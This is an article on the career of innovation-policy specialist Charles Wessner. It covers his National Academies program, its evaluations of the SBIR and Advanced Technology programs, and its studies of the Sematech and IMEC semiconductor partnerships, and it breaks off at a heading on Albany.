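# Charles Wessner: His Career and Work in Innovation Policy

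## Posts, institutions and the program he ran at the National Academies

Charles W. Wessner is an American specialist in innovation policy, the measures governments take to help research become new products, firms and industries. He spent about two decades at the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a nonprofit that advises the federal government under a charter from Congress. There he directed a program that studied how government and industry can share the cost and risk of developing new technology. He now teaches at Georgetown University and is a non-resident senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organization in Washington.

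Much of this work concerns semiconductors, which have brought him into current debates about artificial intelligence. In *Computing Power and Competition*, Wessner (2026) told a House subcommittee what he thought the US chip industry needed. The witness list in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Computing Power and Competition* also includes an Intel executive, the head of a technology trade association and an AI policy director from Vanderbilt University. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, subcommittee member Castor (2026) explained the interest in chips by noting that they supply the processing power to train AI systems, while the US share of world chip manufacturing fell from 36 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2020. That decline raises the question of whether public money can reverse it, which is close to what Wessner's program studied from the 1990s onward.

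### Education and arrival at the Academies

Wessner graduated from Lafayette College in Pennsylvania in 1969 with a degree in international affairs. He then earned a master's degree in law and diplomacy and a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, where he held a Shell fellowship. His earliest documented project at the National Academies dealt with trade disputes over technology.

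None of the biographies published by his later employers and hosts names a job between his doctorate and the Academies. Several mention the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, but as an organization he advised rather than one where he was on staff.

By May 1995, Wessner was a program director at the Board on Science, Technology, and Economic Policy (STEP). The Academies had set up the board in 1991 to bring economics into national decisions on science and technology. Its first members included the economists Michael Spence and Dale Jorgenson, as well as industrialists and investors. The staff list in the National Research Council's *International Friction and Cooperation in High-Technology Development and Trade* (1997) shows Stephen Merrill as STEP's executive director and Wessner beneath him. For the rest of his time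 there, Wessner directed one program under the board, later called Technology, Innovation, and Entrepreneurship, but not the board itself.

The 1997 volume came out of a joint project with economic research institutes in Hamburg and Kiel. Each institution held a conference in 1995, and Wessner organized the one in Washington that May. The panels covered Airbus, trade in semiconductors, technologies with both military and civilian uses, and restrictions on foreign investment. Wessner moderated a session on whether foreign companies should take part in national technology programs. He returned to many of these subjects in his work thirty years later.

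According to CSIS, Wessner founded and directed the program. He was still its director when he appeared before a U.S. Senate committee in the 113th Congress, which opened in January 2013. He probably left around the middle of the 2010s, since he held the post by the spring of 1995 and CSIS says he served for two decades.

### How the Academies make a study

Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 and required it to advise the government on scientific and technical matters. In 1916 the Academy organized the National Research Council, which became the operating arm that carried out studies for the Academies. In *The Small Business Innovation Research Program*, Wessner (2011) told senators that he worked at STEP, which was part of the Research Council.

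A study usually starts with a request from outside the program. One of the best-documented cases is STEP's review of the Advanced Technology Program (ATP), through which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shared the cost of risky research with companies. Wessner writes in *The Advanced Technology Program*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the Senate called for a review and NIST then asked STEP to conduct it. Agencies commonly request evaluations of their own programs, as NIST did here, which makes the evaluators' independence important.

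Committees at the Academies are made up of outside experts. Staff propose members, leadership approves them, and the members are supposed to have a mix of backgrounds. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, chaired the 15-person committee on ATP, whose members came from universities, high-technology companies, venture capital and public policy.

The staff director does much of the work that supports the committee. For the 1995 project, the Research Council had to raise money from companies to supplement a German-American grant, recruit speakers from several governments, commission papers and turn the results into a book, which Wessner edited. The sponsors included Samsung, Hitachi, Siemens and AT&T, all of which had a stake in the policies under discussion. The book carries a notice that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the sponsors'.

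After a committee agrees on its findings, a second group of independent experts reviews the draft before the Academies release it. In *An Assessment of Federal Funding for Private Research and Development*, Wessner (2005) told a Senate subcommittee that the ATP study had gone through this review. He said the study took two years and included three major meetings, two major reports and a number of detailed research papers.

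A consensus report results from that procedure, and the Academies stand behind its findings. A symposium summary, which has a lower status, records what speakers said at a meeting, and no committee has to agree with it. The National Research Council's *SBIR Program Diversity and Assessment Challenges* (2004), for example, reports on a single day of talks in October 2002. The 1995 project produced both kinds of document: Wessner's volume of papers and proceedings, and a separate final report that the Research Council prepared under the direction of a multinational steering committee. Readers who cite "a National Academies report" edited by Wessner should check which kind it is.

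### What Wessner can take credit for

Wessner can fairly claim credit for designing the program, choosing many of its subjects and speakers, commissioning research and editing the volumes, but the committees were responsible for the findings and recommendations in the consensus reports. Wellcome Collection's catalogue page *Wessner, Charles W* lists him as editor of the 2001 ATP report and of a 1999 review of a science park at Sandia National Laboratories.

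In 2005 Wessner told senators that the views he offered were his own but that his testimony also incorporated the ATP committee's recommendations. In practice the two are hard to separate. He said the assessment showed ATP to be "definitively meeting its Congressional mandate." The committee's milder finding, which he quoted at the end of the same testimony, called ATP "an effective federal partnership program" that had shown "considerable success" in advancing useful technologies. Other passages read as Wessner's own advocacy, including an appeal for a well-funded ATP and a warning about research moving to China and India. His testimony is good evidence of his own views, but the committee's report is a safer source for its findings.

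Biographies blur the line further. CSIS writes that he "produced" a series of reports in collaboration with Moore and with William Spencer, who had headed the chip research consortium Sematech. The Council of Canadian Academies' *Charles Wessner* (2006) places the review of public-private partnerships under Moore's direction, which is closer to how the Academies assign responsibility. The Research Council's biography of October 2002, the Canadian one of September 2006 and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Charles W. Wessner*, posted in about 2013, all credit him with expertise on "the special needs and benefits" of high-technology industry. These look like versions of one text, so their agreement about his standing does not amount to three separate judgments, though they are useful for dates and titles.

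### The program's main studies

The ATP review is the best example of what the program was trying to establish. ATP always had opponents. In 2001 the Bush administration wanted to suspend new grants and move the money to NIST's own laboratories, and Vernon Ehlers, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, said the time had come for "a definitive decision," according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 2001). The review committee published its favorable findings the same year.

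Wessner based his 2005 case for ATP on what Ehlers had called the "Valley of Death," the gap between federal funding for basic research and private investment in product development. Investors know less about a new technology than its inventors do, so they are reluctant to invest. Wessner argued that venture capital does not close the gap, because most of it goes to firms that are further along. In 2004, startup and seed-stage companies received about $346 million of the $20.9 billion in US venture investment, or less than 2 percent.

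Maryann Feldman and Maryellen Kelley, two researchers working for the Academies' study, tested the standard objection to ATP, that companies would have done the research without government money. They followed up companies that had applied to the program in 1998. A year after the funding decisions, about 70 percent of the unsuccessful applicants had not gone ahead with their projects, and most of the others were working on a smaller scale than they had proposed. Award winners were also more likely to attract private money, which Wessner called a "halo effect."

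This is evidence against the objection, though weaker than Wessner made it sound. ATP chose projects partly on technical and commercial merit, so differences in quality may explain why the winners drew investors and the rejected projects stalled. Comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of good selection. His historical argument has a similar weakness. He listed federal support for the telegraph, aircraft, radio, semiconductors and the internet to show that government has often backed the right technology, but a list of successes cannot show how often such support fails.

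The ATP study was one part of a larger review of public-private partnerships in the United States, which also took in research consortia and science parks and which Lafayette College counts at 11 volumes. By October 2002, according to the Research Council, the studies Wessner had directed there had generated more than 15 reports. They included one on the competitiveness of the US aerospace industry that the White House had initiated. The program's other main studies were these:

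- *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* examined the technologies behind the rise in US productivity growth in the late 1990s and asked what policies might keep it going. National Academies Press' *Biographies of Speakers* describes the work as nearly complete in September 2006.
- *Comparative Innovation Policy: Best Practice for the 21st Century* looked at how other governments support new technology. It grew directly out of the partnerships review, and part of it dealt with Flanders, home of the microelectronics center IMEC.
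- *Rising to the Challenge: U.S. Innovation Policy for the Global Economy* set out the competition the United States faced from foreign innovation programs and proposed policies in response. ITIF describes it as a study of best practice in global innovation programs, so it appears to be where the comparative work ended up.
- *21st Century Manufacturing* assessed the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program that helps smaller manufacturers improve their methods. It was under way in about 2013, as was a companion study of innovation programs run by states and regions.

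Congress also asked the Research Council for a long assessment of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the federal program that reserves part of agencies' research budgets for awards to small firms. In *The Small Business Innovation Research Program* (2006), Wessner described that assessment to senators while it was in progress.

These studies focus more on programs than on theory. Most examine how a specific scheme selects and funds projects and whether it meets its founders' goals. That makes them useful to the officials who run such schemes, but less suited to deciding whether the same money would do more good elsewhere, the question that skeptics of industrial policy (government support for particular industries) tend to raise.

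### Foreign advisory roles, teaching and honors

Alongside his comparative work, Wessner held an unusual number of foreign appointments. The fullest list comes from the Science Council of Japan, which hosted him as a speaker. According to that list, he advised the OECD's Committee on Science and Technology Policy, Mexico's National Council on Science and Technology, and the technology agencies of Finland (Tekes) and Sweden (Vinnova). He was a member of the Norwegian Technology Forum, of advisory groups to the prime ministers of Taiwan and Lithuania, and of a US-Russian council on innovation that Presidents Bush and Putin had established. He also sat on the board of a science park in Vilnius. In 2006 he served on the Canadian academies' panel on the state of science and technology in Canada. The Japanese list gives no dates or terms for the roles it includes, and some may have involved little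 more than an occasional meeting.

Wessner's advisory work for foreign governments bears on how to read his arguments. In his 2005 testimony, he cited Finland's Tekes, which had $540 million for a country of five million people, as an example of the competition the Advanced Technology Program (ATP) faced. He also called the programs at Taiwan's main industrial research institute "superb." He advised the governments of both Finland and Taiwan, so he could describe their programs from firsthand knowledge, but he was also praising governments that sought his advice.

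Judging by their titles, his academic posts before Georgetown were part-time or honorary. In 2004 he was an adjunct professor at George Washington University's Elliott School and a research fellow at Indiana University. He was also a special professor at Nottingham, in England, and a research professor at the Max Planck institute in Jena, Germany, that studied economic systems. The Japanese list adds a visiting professorship at the University of Vilnius and gives his George Washington title as "Professor." Lafayette's "adjunct" is more exact, since he had a full-time job at the Academies.

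The Academies named him a National Academies Scholar shortly before September 2006. In about 2013, ITIF wrote that the French president had recently nominated him as an Officer of the Order of Merit. CSIS connects the award with his work on transatlantic cooperation.

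## The review of federal research awards to small firms

Congress created Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) in 1982, partly out of concern that American research spending was producing too little commercial advantage. Each federal agency that spends $100 million or more a year on outside research must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for small firms, up from 2.5 percent when Wessner's program studied SBIR. Eleven agencies now take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies awarded about $1.85 billion in 2005 and $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022. A smaller companion program, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), requires firms to work with a university or other research institution.

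### How a firm moves through the program

A firm starts with a Phase I award to test whether its idea is feasible. It can then compete for a larger Phase II award to develop the technology. Cohen et al. (2026), three participants in the Academies' recent reviews of the program, write that the limits are now $305,000 for Phase I and $2 million for Phase II. In the years Wessner's study covered, the standard amounts were about $100,000 and $750,000. Phase III carries no SBIR money, so the firm has to find a government contract, an investor or paying customers.

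One of the firms in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the SBIR Program* (2008) is ISCA Technology, which the entomologist Agenor Mafra-Neto founded in California in 1996. The company sold insect traps to growers in Brazil. In January 1999 the Brazilian currency fell and a customer defaulted on a large order, which nearly put ISCA out of business. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was then looking for proposals on sensors, and ISCA offered to build traps that would count insects automatically and send the counts over the internet. NSF gave it $100,000 for Phase I and $499,700 for Phase II.

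NSF later added a $250,000 supplement, which it offers to firms that can raise matching funds. The match is supposed to show that someone outside the program believes in the product. ISCA met the requirement with money from the Advanced Technology Program (ATP). The company received about $3.2 million from SBIR in all, including awards from other agencies. By 2004 it had 12 employees and revenue of about $2.4 million, with about 40 percent still coming from government grants. Mafra-Neto said SBIR had saved the company, but that the wait between Phase I and Phase II had put other companies out of business.

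Immersion, a company that adds the sense of touch to computer products, received 48 awards worth $12 million. It grew to about 141 employees and $24 million in annual revenue, and eventually had almost no need for government research money.

### The study Congress ordered

When Congress renewed SBIR in late 2000, it told the National Research Council to study how well the program was working. Wessner directed the study for a committee. It covered the Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA, the Department of Energy and NSF, which together accounted for about 96 percent of SBIR spending. The committee had to judge the program against four goals Congress had set: stimulating innovation, bringing more of it to market, meeting agencies' research needs through small firms, and widening participation by women and minorities. The committee also looked for ways to run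 the program better.

The committee did not consider whether SBIR should exist. The National Research Council said so when it described the method for a second round of studies, noting that Congress had already decided the matter. A favorable verdict from the committee therefore means only that SBIR was doing much of what Congress wanted.

The researchers combined agency records, interviews and company case studies with several surveys. The most important survey covered Phase II projects funded from 1992 to 2001. The researchers sampled 6,408 projects and could reach 4,523 of them. They received 1,916 replies, from 42 percent of the projects they could reach and 30 percent of the whole sample.

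The committee concluded that SBIR was "sound in concept and effective in practice." About 47 percent of the projects in the survey had produced sales, and another 18 percent had none yet but expected them. About 29 percent had led to at least one patent. The National Research Council found that sales were very unevenly spread. Among the 790 projects that reported sales figures above zero, the average was about $2.4 million, but almost three-quarters had sales of $1 million or less. More than half of total sales came from 26 projects, and the other 764 averaged less than $1.25 million.

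Firms were also asked what they would have done without the award. Thirty-eight percent said they definitely would not have gone ahead with the project, and 33 percent said they probably would not have. The Government Accountability Office, which audits programs for Congress, had received similar answers in the 1980s. Its *Assessment of SBIR Programs* reported a combined figure of 64 percent.

The committee's recommendations mostly left the program's design alone:

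- Congress should let agencies raise the standard awards to $150,000 for Phase I and about $1 million for Phase II, because inflation had cut their real value by roughly 35 percent since 1995.
- Firms should still have to complete Phase I before Phase II. Each additional Phase II award cost as much as 7.5 Phase I awards, so a direct route could have drained money from early tests.
- Agencies should evaluate their programs regularly, with extra money for management and data. The committee favored a small increase in the set-aside, worth some $35 million to $40 million a year.
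- Agencies should shorten the wait for awards and do more to reach firms owned by women and minorities. At the Defense Department, the minority-owned share of Phase I awards had fallen below 10 percent in 2004 and 2005.

Wessner testified about SBIR to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship in July 2006, before these conclusions were published. He told the senators that he would draw on a conference report about SBIR as a source of early-stage finance, rather than on the findings of the study, which was then in its final stages. This was a clearer separation than in his ATP testimony a year earlier, and it means that the 2006 statement is not a source for the study's findings. He testified to senators on the program again in 2011.

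### What the survey answers can show

The survey is good evidence that many SBIR projects led to products and that a few of those products sold very well. It also shows what owners and researchers thought the money had done for them. The exact figures are less certain because some biases in the survey would raise them and others would lower them.

Some features of the survey make the program look better than it was. Failed firms are hard to find, and successful ones are more likely to reply. The National Research Council also included in the sample every project known to have reached $10 million in combined sales and investment. That was a reasonable way to avoid missing the rare big successes, but it raises the average.

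Other biases lead surveys to understate sales. Sales can take years to begin. When NIH resurveyed its award winners three years after a 2002 survey, the share with sales had risen from 29 to 63 percent. The Council's survey also gave less weight to firms with many awards, which had higher sales per project in Defense Department data. ITIF's *Solving the Surveyor's Dilemma* (2020) used a much more complete survey of Navy and Air Force projects, with answers for 93 percent of 7,216 awards, and concluded that ordinary surveys substantially undercount sales.

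The survey's larger problem was that it had no comparison group, which a better response rate would not fix. A firm that says it would have dropped its project without the award is guessing, and it may want the program to continue. Even accurate sales figures do not show how much the firm would have sold without SBIR.

The Council explained that it had no comparison group because the options it considered, which were other agency programs, comparisons among the five agencies, and venture capital, each differed too much from SBIR in aims or timing. These objections are fair, but that discussion left out the most obvious comparison, firms that had applied and lost, which Feldman and Kelley had used in the ATP review. The SBIR committee did see the value of stronger tests, since it recommended that agencies test program changes by randomly assigning firms to the new approach or the old one.

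### Evaluations with comparison groups

Three economists have tried to measure what the awards themselves caused, and their answers differ.

Josh Lerner, in *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999), compared SBIR winners with similar firms over about ten years. The winners were more likely to attract venture capital and grew faster, but the faster growth appeared only in places where venture investors were already active. Lerner matched the firms on size and industry, so the agencies may simply have picked the better ones.

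Scott Wallsten addressed that problem more directly in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000). He used differences in available SBIR money to separate the effect of winning an award from the qualities of the firms that win. He found no effect on employment, and he found evidence that each SBIR dollar replaced about a dollar the firm would have spent on research itself. If this were true of the whole program, most of the firms that told the Council they would have dropped their projects without the award would have been wrong.

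Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) has the most convincing design. Energy Department officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those at the top. Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, because the two groups should have been much alike before the decision. A Phase I award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital and increased its patents and its likelihood of earning revenue. Phase II awards had much weaker effects.

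Howell's Phase I results support the Council's general view that early money can make a difference, and its advice to protect Phase I. But the Council's committee thought an award helped partly by signaling to investors that a firm was promising. Howell found little evidence of this and concluded that the money mattered because it let firms build and test prototypes. The weak results for Phase II are also awkward for the Council, whose main survey was about Phase II projects.

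Wallsten's result is harder to reconcile with the survey. One plausible explanation is that SBIR does more for firms that cannot raise money elsewhere. Howell found larger effects among such firms, while Wallsten's research-spending data came from publicly traded companies, which usually have other sources of finance. Howell's findings deserve the most weight, but they come from one department and may not apply to the Defense Department, which often intends to buy what it funds and accounted for more than half of the program at the time of the Council's study.

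### The later Academies reviews

The National Academies' second round of SBIR reviews included *SBIR at the National Science Foundation* (2015), which used agency data, a new survey and in-depth studies of 12 companies. More recent reviews, run by other staff, make greater use of comparisons.

Cohen et al. report that, in the NSF review, award winners were more likely than firms without awards to publish, patent, raise private capital, be acquired or sell shares to the public. They also write that firms in the Defense Department's program attract more than four dollars in other defense funding for every SBIR or STTR dollar. That ratio doesn't show how much of the other funding resulted from the awards. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) compares firms that had defense awards with firms that had SBIR or STTR awards from other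 agencies on several outcomes. Firms that apply to the Defense Department presumably want defense work already, so some of the difference between the two groups would exist without the program.

Cohen et al. conclude from these reviews that the programs work. They know the evidence well, but they are also defending reports they helped produce. Cohen directed the defense study, and Stern chaired its committee with Feldman, who had worked on the ATP review.

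### Firms that win many awards

Critics have long complained about "SBIR mills," companies that depend on one award after another and rarely sell anything. The 2008 committee found little evidence that such firms were a serious problem. It advised agencies to stop using quotas to limit frequent applicants and to judge each firm by the quality of its proposals and its past results.

The National Research Council supported this view with a list of the five companies that had won the most Phase II awards, led by Foster-Miller with 260. Radiation Monitoring Devices had sold $132.5 million worth of a probe that helps surgeons locate tumors. Creare, with 190 awards, worked for two decades and through more than a dozen SBIR projects on technology that was later used in a cooler for the Hubble Space Telescope. The list names 22 projects with at least $10 million in sales or investment, equal to about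 2 percent of the five companies' 1,029 Phase II awards. It shows that frequent winners sometimes have large successes, but gives little information about the rest of their work.

The Defense Department's sales data are stronger evidence. Firms with more than 15 awards averaged $1.39 million in sales per project, against $750,000 for firms with fewer. Lerner, by contrast, found no additional growth among firms that won several awards. But a specialist defense supplier could have high sales per project without growing much.

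Congress has since sided partly with the critics, passing a law that requires agencies to limit how many proposals a firm can submit from fiscal 2027. Cohen et al. object that this adds paperwork without removing the performance tests that experienced firms already face. They argue that repeated awards at the Defense Department often reflect skills the government needs. NSF, by contrast, has deliberately favored new applicants, and Cohen et al. think that suits its role.

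### Firms owned by venture capital

The dispute over venture capital began over the meaning of "individuals" in SBIR's ownership requirement. A 2002 directive from the Small Business Administration, which oversees the program, required individuals who were US citizens or permanent residents to own at least 51 percent of a firm that received an award. In 2003 the agency's appeals office ruled that venture capital firms did not count as individuals, and Cognetix, a biotechnology company in Utah, lost its grant. The agency confirmed the ownership requirement in a December 2004 rule.

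Biotechnology companies protested that they needed both SBIR awards and money from investment funds, because bringing a drug to market costs far more than SBIR provides. Thomas Bigger of Paratek Pharmaceuticals testified on the issue at the July 2006 hearing where Wessner also appeared. Opponents replied that a company controlled by investment funds was no longer really a small business. They also feared that such companies would use the awards for safer product development and crowd out riskier research.

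The committee thought both sides were exaggerating. About 50 of the 200 companies with the most Phase II awards from NIH had received venture capital, and some of these remained eligible because the investors held less than half of the company. But the venture-backed group included some of the program's best performers. The 50 companies had received about $1.59 billion from investors and $272 million from NIH's SBIR program. The committee mainly criticized the government for changing the rule without studying the likely effects, which NIH commissioned the Academies to study afterward. Congress compromised in its 2011 reauthorization, which allowed agencies to give a limited share of their SBIR money to firms with majority venture ownership.

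### The program's legal status

SBIR has always depended on Congress to renew it, and renewal has become difficult. After lawmakers failed to agree in 2008, a series of short extensions kept the program going until December 2011, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Its authority expired again on September 30, 2025, this time without an extension. Agencies stopped making new awards for about six months, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

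The Senate passed a new bill by voice vote on March 3, 2026, and the House passed it 345 to 41 on March 17, according to the *Federal Policy Update* (2026) from the IEDC, an association of economic developers. President Trump signed the bill on April 13, authorizing SBIR and STTR through September 30, 2031.

The law also expands the grounds on which agencies must reject a firm over foreign ties. Agencies were already checking for such ties. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*, released in November 2026, reported that five agencies had reviewed more than 28,000 proposals over two years and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks.

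The law also creates awards of up to $30 million for firms that have won a Phase II award and need help getting a prototype into use. Agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR may devote up to 0.5 percent of that spending to these awards. Each firm must match the award dollar for dollar, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the matching funds can come from other federal programs as well as private investors. As with ISCA's supplement, a firm could therefore meet the requirement without any private investment.

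## Studies of semiconductor partnerships, from Sematech to Albany

Besides the federal small-business awards, which go to one firm at a time, Wessner studied partnerships in which competing chip companies share the cost of research, usually with a government paying part of it. He published on three of them: the Sematech consortium in Texas, the IMEC research center in Belgium, and the group of laboratories and factories that New York State helped build around Albany.

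### How Sematech worked

In the late 1970s US companies had roughly 90 percent of the world market for DRAMs, the memory chips that then drove advances in chip manufacturing. By 1985 they had less than 10 percent, according to the National Research Council's *Introduction* (2003) to a volume Wessner edited. Japanese companies had access to cheaper capital, built factories quickly and cut their prices. Intel and several other US companies stopped making DRAMs, and defense officials worried about relying on foreign chips for weapons.

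US chip companies founded Sematech in 1987 to improve their manufacturing. By 1988 it had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each company paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department matched the members' money with up to $100 million a year, which gave Sematech an annual budget of about $200 million. The Research Council put the program's funding at $850 million for 1989 to 1996.

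Sematech could not sell chips. It ran a research plant in Austin, where about 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for six months to two and a half years. They took what they learned back to their employers. Only US-owned companies could join, and in 1988 Sematech rejected Hitachi's American subsidiary and NEC, which had a US factory. *Between Promise and Performance* (2019) notes that members could still form their own alliances with foreign companies.

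The government had little control over the research. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had a nonvoting seat on the board, and the federal money came as grants rather than contracts with fixed targets. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study of Sematech's lessons for current policy, credits this arrangement with letting the consortium change direction when its first plan ran into trouble.

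### From shared production research to suppliers

The first plan was for members to develop better production methods together. Sematech bought chip-making machines, tested them on its own production line and passed on the results. But the members were rivals, and few wanted to contribute their best processes. It was easier for them to cooperate on improving the machines they all bought from outside suppliers, because this exposed fewer of their secrets.

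Sematech quickly increased its spending on projects with equipment makers, from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million two years later, out of a budget of $233 million. It agreed performance targets with the suppliers and helped pay for the next generation of their machines. In 1993 it announced that it could make chips with features of 0.35 microns using only American equipment, one of its main technical goals.

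Some members thought this was the wrong job for the consortium. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that Sematech had given up developing advanced processes to give money to equipment companies.

Smaller companies outside the consortium had a different complaint. Sematech at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members the machines it had helped develop. T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, became a public critic after his engineers could not get one of these machines. He also objected that the $1 million minimum fee was too high for a company the size of Cypress. Sematech dropped the one-year ban in 1991, but members could still choose to buy new equipment first.

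The supplier strategy also led to what CSIS calls perhaps Sematech's biggest failure. The consortium put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon, but GCA closed anyway. CSIS concludes that the United States cannot build a chip supply chain from domestic companies alone.

Sematech's less expensive work may have been just as useful to its members. In one exercise, companies anonymously shared about 50 measures of factory performance so each could see how it compared. One member found that it paid the most for electricity and used the figures to negotiate a lower rate.

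Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement. Sematech had begun working with foreign companies by then, and in 1999 it reorganized as International Sematech, with eight US and five foreign members.

### What "Securing the Future" concluded

Gordon Moore and William Spencer convened an international conference on government support for the chip industry in October 2000. Wessner edited the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), which contains the conference proceedings, several research papers and conclusions that are the committee's rather than his.

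In the National Research Council's chapter *Findings and Recommendations* (2003), the committee wrote that Sematech was "widely perceived as effective in accomplishing its goals." It pointed out that members had kept paying after the subsidy ended, that foreign companies had joined, and that other governments had copied the model. It also thought the Defense Department had got what it wanted, a US industry able to supply advanced chips at low cost.

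The committee recommended modest steps rather than a new Sematech: more federal money for university research on semiconductors, more partnerships among universities, companies and government, and incentives to attract students. Bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering had fallen from about 24,000 in 1988 to under 14,000 in 1997.

The committee was more farsighted about where chips would be made. It described the rise of foundries, mostly Taiwanese factories that make chips designed and sold by other companies, and noted concern that new manufacturing technology might come to depend on them. It said the long-term effects of foundries were unclear, since cheap access to good factories also helped American design companies. It also listed China as a future competitor.

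Moore and Spencer both had a stake in the subject. Moore's company, Intel, was one of Sematech's original members, and Spencer had run the consortium from 1990 to 1997. The committee's advice on organizing a consortium drew on Spencer's remarks. Both men were well qualified to explain how Sematech worked, but much of the case for its success rests on the opinions of people in the industry, and they were two of the most prominent.

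Other countries copied Sematech, but that is weak evidence, for the same reason. American companies had partly modeled Sematech on a Japanese research program of the late 1970s because they believed it had worked. In the 1990s Japanese companies set up new consortia influenced by Sematech because they believed that it, too, had succeeded.

The members' decision to keep paying is better evidence, because it cost them money. It shows that most of them valued Sematech by 1996. It is harder to say whether they had needed the subsidy, since companies willing to pay the whole cost in 1997 might have paid it earlier. The best argument for the public money is that it persuaded competitors to try working together. Silicon Valley executives had been reluctant to cooperate with each other and even more reluctant to work with the government.

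### What economists found

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how Sematech affected its members' research spending. They considered two possible reasons for companies to join. The first was to commit jointly to research that no company would want to fund alone because it would also benefit competitors. In that case members should spend more, and a subsidy might be justified. The second was to share results and avoid duplicating work. Members would then spend less, and Irwin and Klenow argued that companies had enough reason to do this without public money.

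Sharing research could save companies a lot of money. If 14 companies of equal size each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government doubles the total, the pool is worth 28 percent of one company's sales. A company that can use only a tenth of the research still gets work worth 2.8 percent of its sales for a fee of 1 percent. It can cut its total research spending by 1.8 percent of sales and know as much as before.

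Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other US chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's age, its past research spending and industry conditions each year. They estimated that membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales, or about $300 million a year based on members' 1991 sales. They concluded that Sematech had mainly helped its members share research. Their estimates of its effect on investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful.

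The $300 million figure is uncertain because the sample included only 6 of the 14 members, and 2 of those 6 left in 1992. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the adjustments missed.

*Securing the Future* included a direct reply, *SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang (2003). They reported substantial errors in the original results, added more companies and extended the data to 1998. They still found that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but the estimates varied greatly with the choice of companies and years.

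Flamm and Wang also disputed what a fall in spending would mean. Companies that commit to joint research can end up spending less in total if only a little of each company's work benefits the others, so lower spending does not show that sharing was the only motive or that the subsidy was wasted. They thought the only certain conclusion was that many members found Sematech worth paying for.

Flamm was not neutral either. According to a 2006 National Academies Press biography, he had been a senior Defense Department official from 1993 to 1995, when the department was funding Sematech, and he was working with International Sematech on a tool for choosing its investments. Still, his objections to Irwin and Klenow should be judged on their data and logic, and his own results were not very favorable to Sematech.

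Flamm and Wang describe one other study that bears on the subsidy, in which John Horrigan looked at how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. The announcements helped members such as IBM that both made chips and used them in their own computers, but did little for companies that only made chips. There were signs that non-members gained too. If so, some of the benefit went to companies that had paid nothing, which is the usual argument for public funding.

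Together, these studies suggest that Sematech made its members' research more efficient. None of them measured the benefit to the country as a whole, so they don't show whether taxpayers got good value.

### Other explanations for the recovery

The US chip industry recovered in the years after Sematech's founding, but several other things changed at about the same time. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. Demand was moving from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strongest, to microprocessors, where American design skills mattered more. Intel stopped making DRAM memory chips and became one of the world's most profitable chip makers.

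The 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan was another cause. It was meant to stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost and to open Japan's market to foreign producers. When the US government decided that Japan was not complying, President Reagan put 100 percent duties on $300 million of Japanese goods. Sales below cost then stopped, and foreign companies reached a 20 percent share of the Japanese market at the end of 1992. American companies gained, and the higher DRAM prices also helped Korean producers enter the market.

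The timing of the recovery counts against giving Sematech most of the credit. Irwin and Klenow found that industry profits began to rise in 1988, when the consortium was barely running. Sematech's work on equipment, its most substantial contribution, came mostly after that.

The committee accepted much of this. It compared the recovery to a three-legged stool that rested on trade policy, joint research and the companies' own efforts, and wrote that American companies had restored the US market share "in the end." That judgment is sensible, although no one has measured how much each factor contributed. Sematech probably strengthened a recovery that had other causes. Sematech's harshest critics went further. *DRAM Scam*, a 1992 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the consortium's record a warning to anyone who wanted to copy it.

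### IMEC and "Innovative Flanders"

IMEC, in the Flemish city of Leuven, combines public funding with payments from companies that take part in its research. Unlike Sematech in its early years, it routinely works with foreign companies. Texas Instruments belonged to Sematech and took part in IMEC's work, and the same manager represented the company on advisory groups at both.

Wessner's program held a symposium on Flemish innovation policy in 2006, which led to the volume *Innovative Flanders*. CSIS describes the book as a review of IMEC's role. The speakers included the head of the Flemish government's economics and innovation department, a board member of the region's technology agency, and staff from Texas Instruments and Sematech. Many of them ran or used the programs under discussion, so they could explain how the programs operated but could not evaluate them independently.

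*Securing the Future* makes more direct claims about results but offers little support for them. The committee wrote that IMEC and two other European programs had helped reverse the decline of Europe's microelectronics industry. It did not estimate IMEC's contribution separately, and, as in the American case, other factors could explain the reversal.

IMEC is more useful as an example of how to organize a research center than as proof that such centers revive an industry. It shows that a region can attract foreign companies to shared research without requiring local ownership. New York took a similar approach.

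### Albany and "Regional Renaissance"

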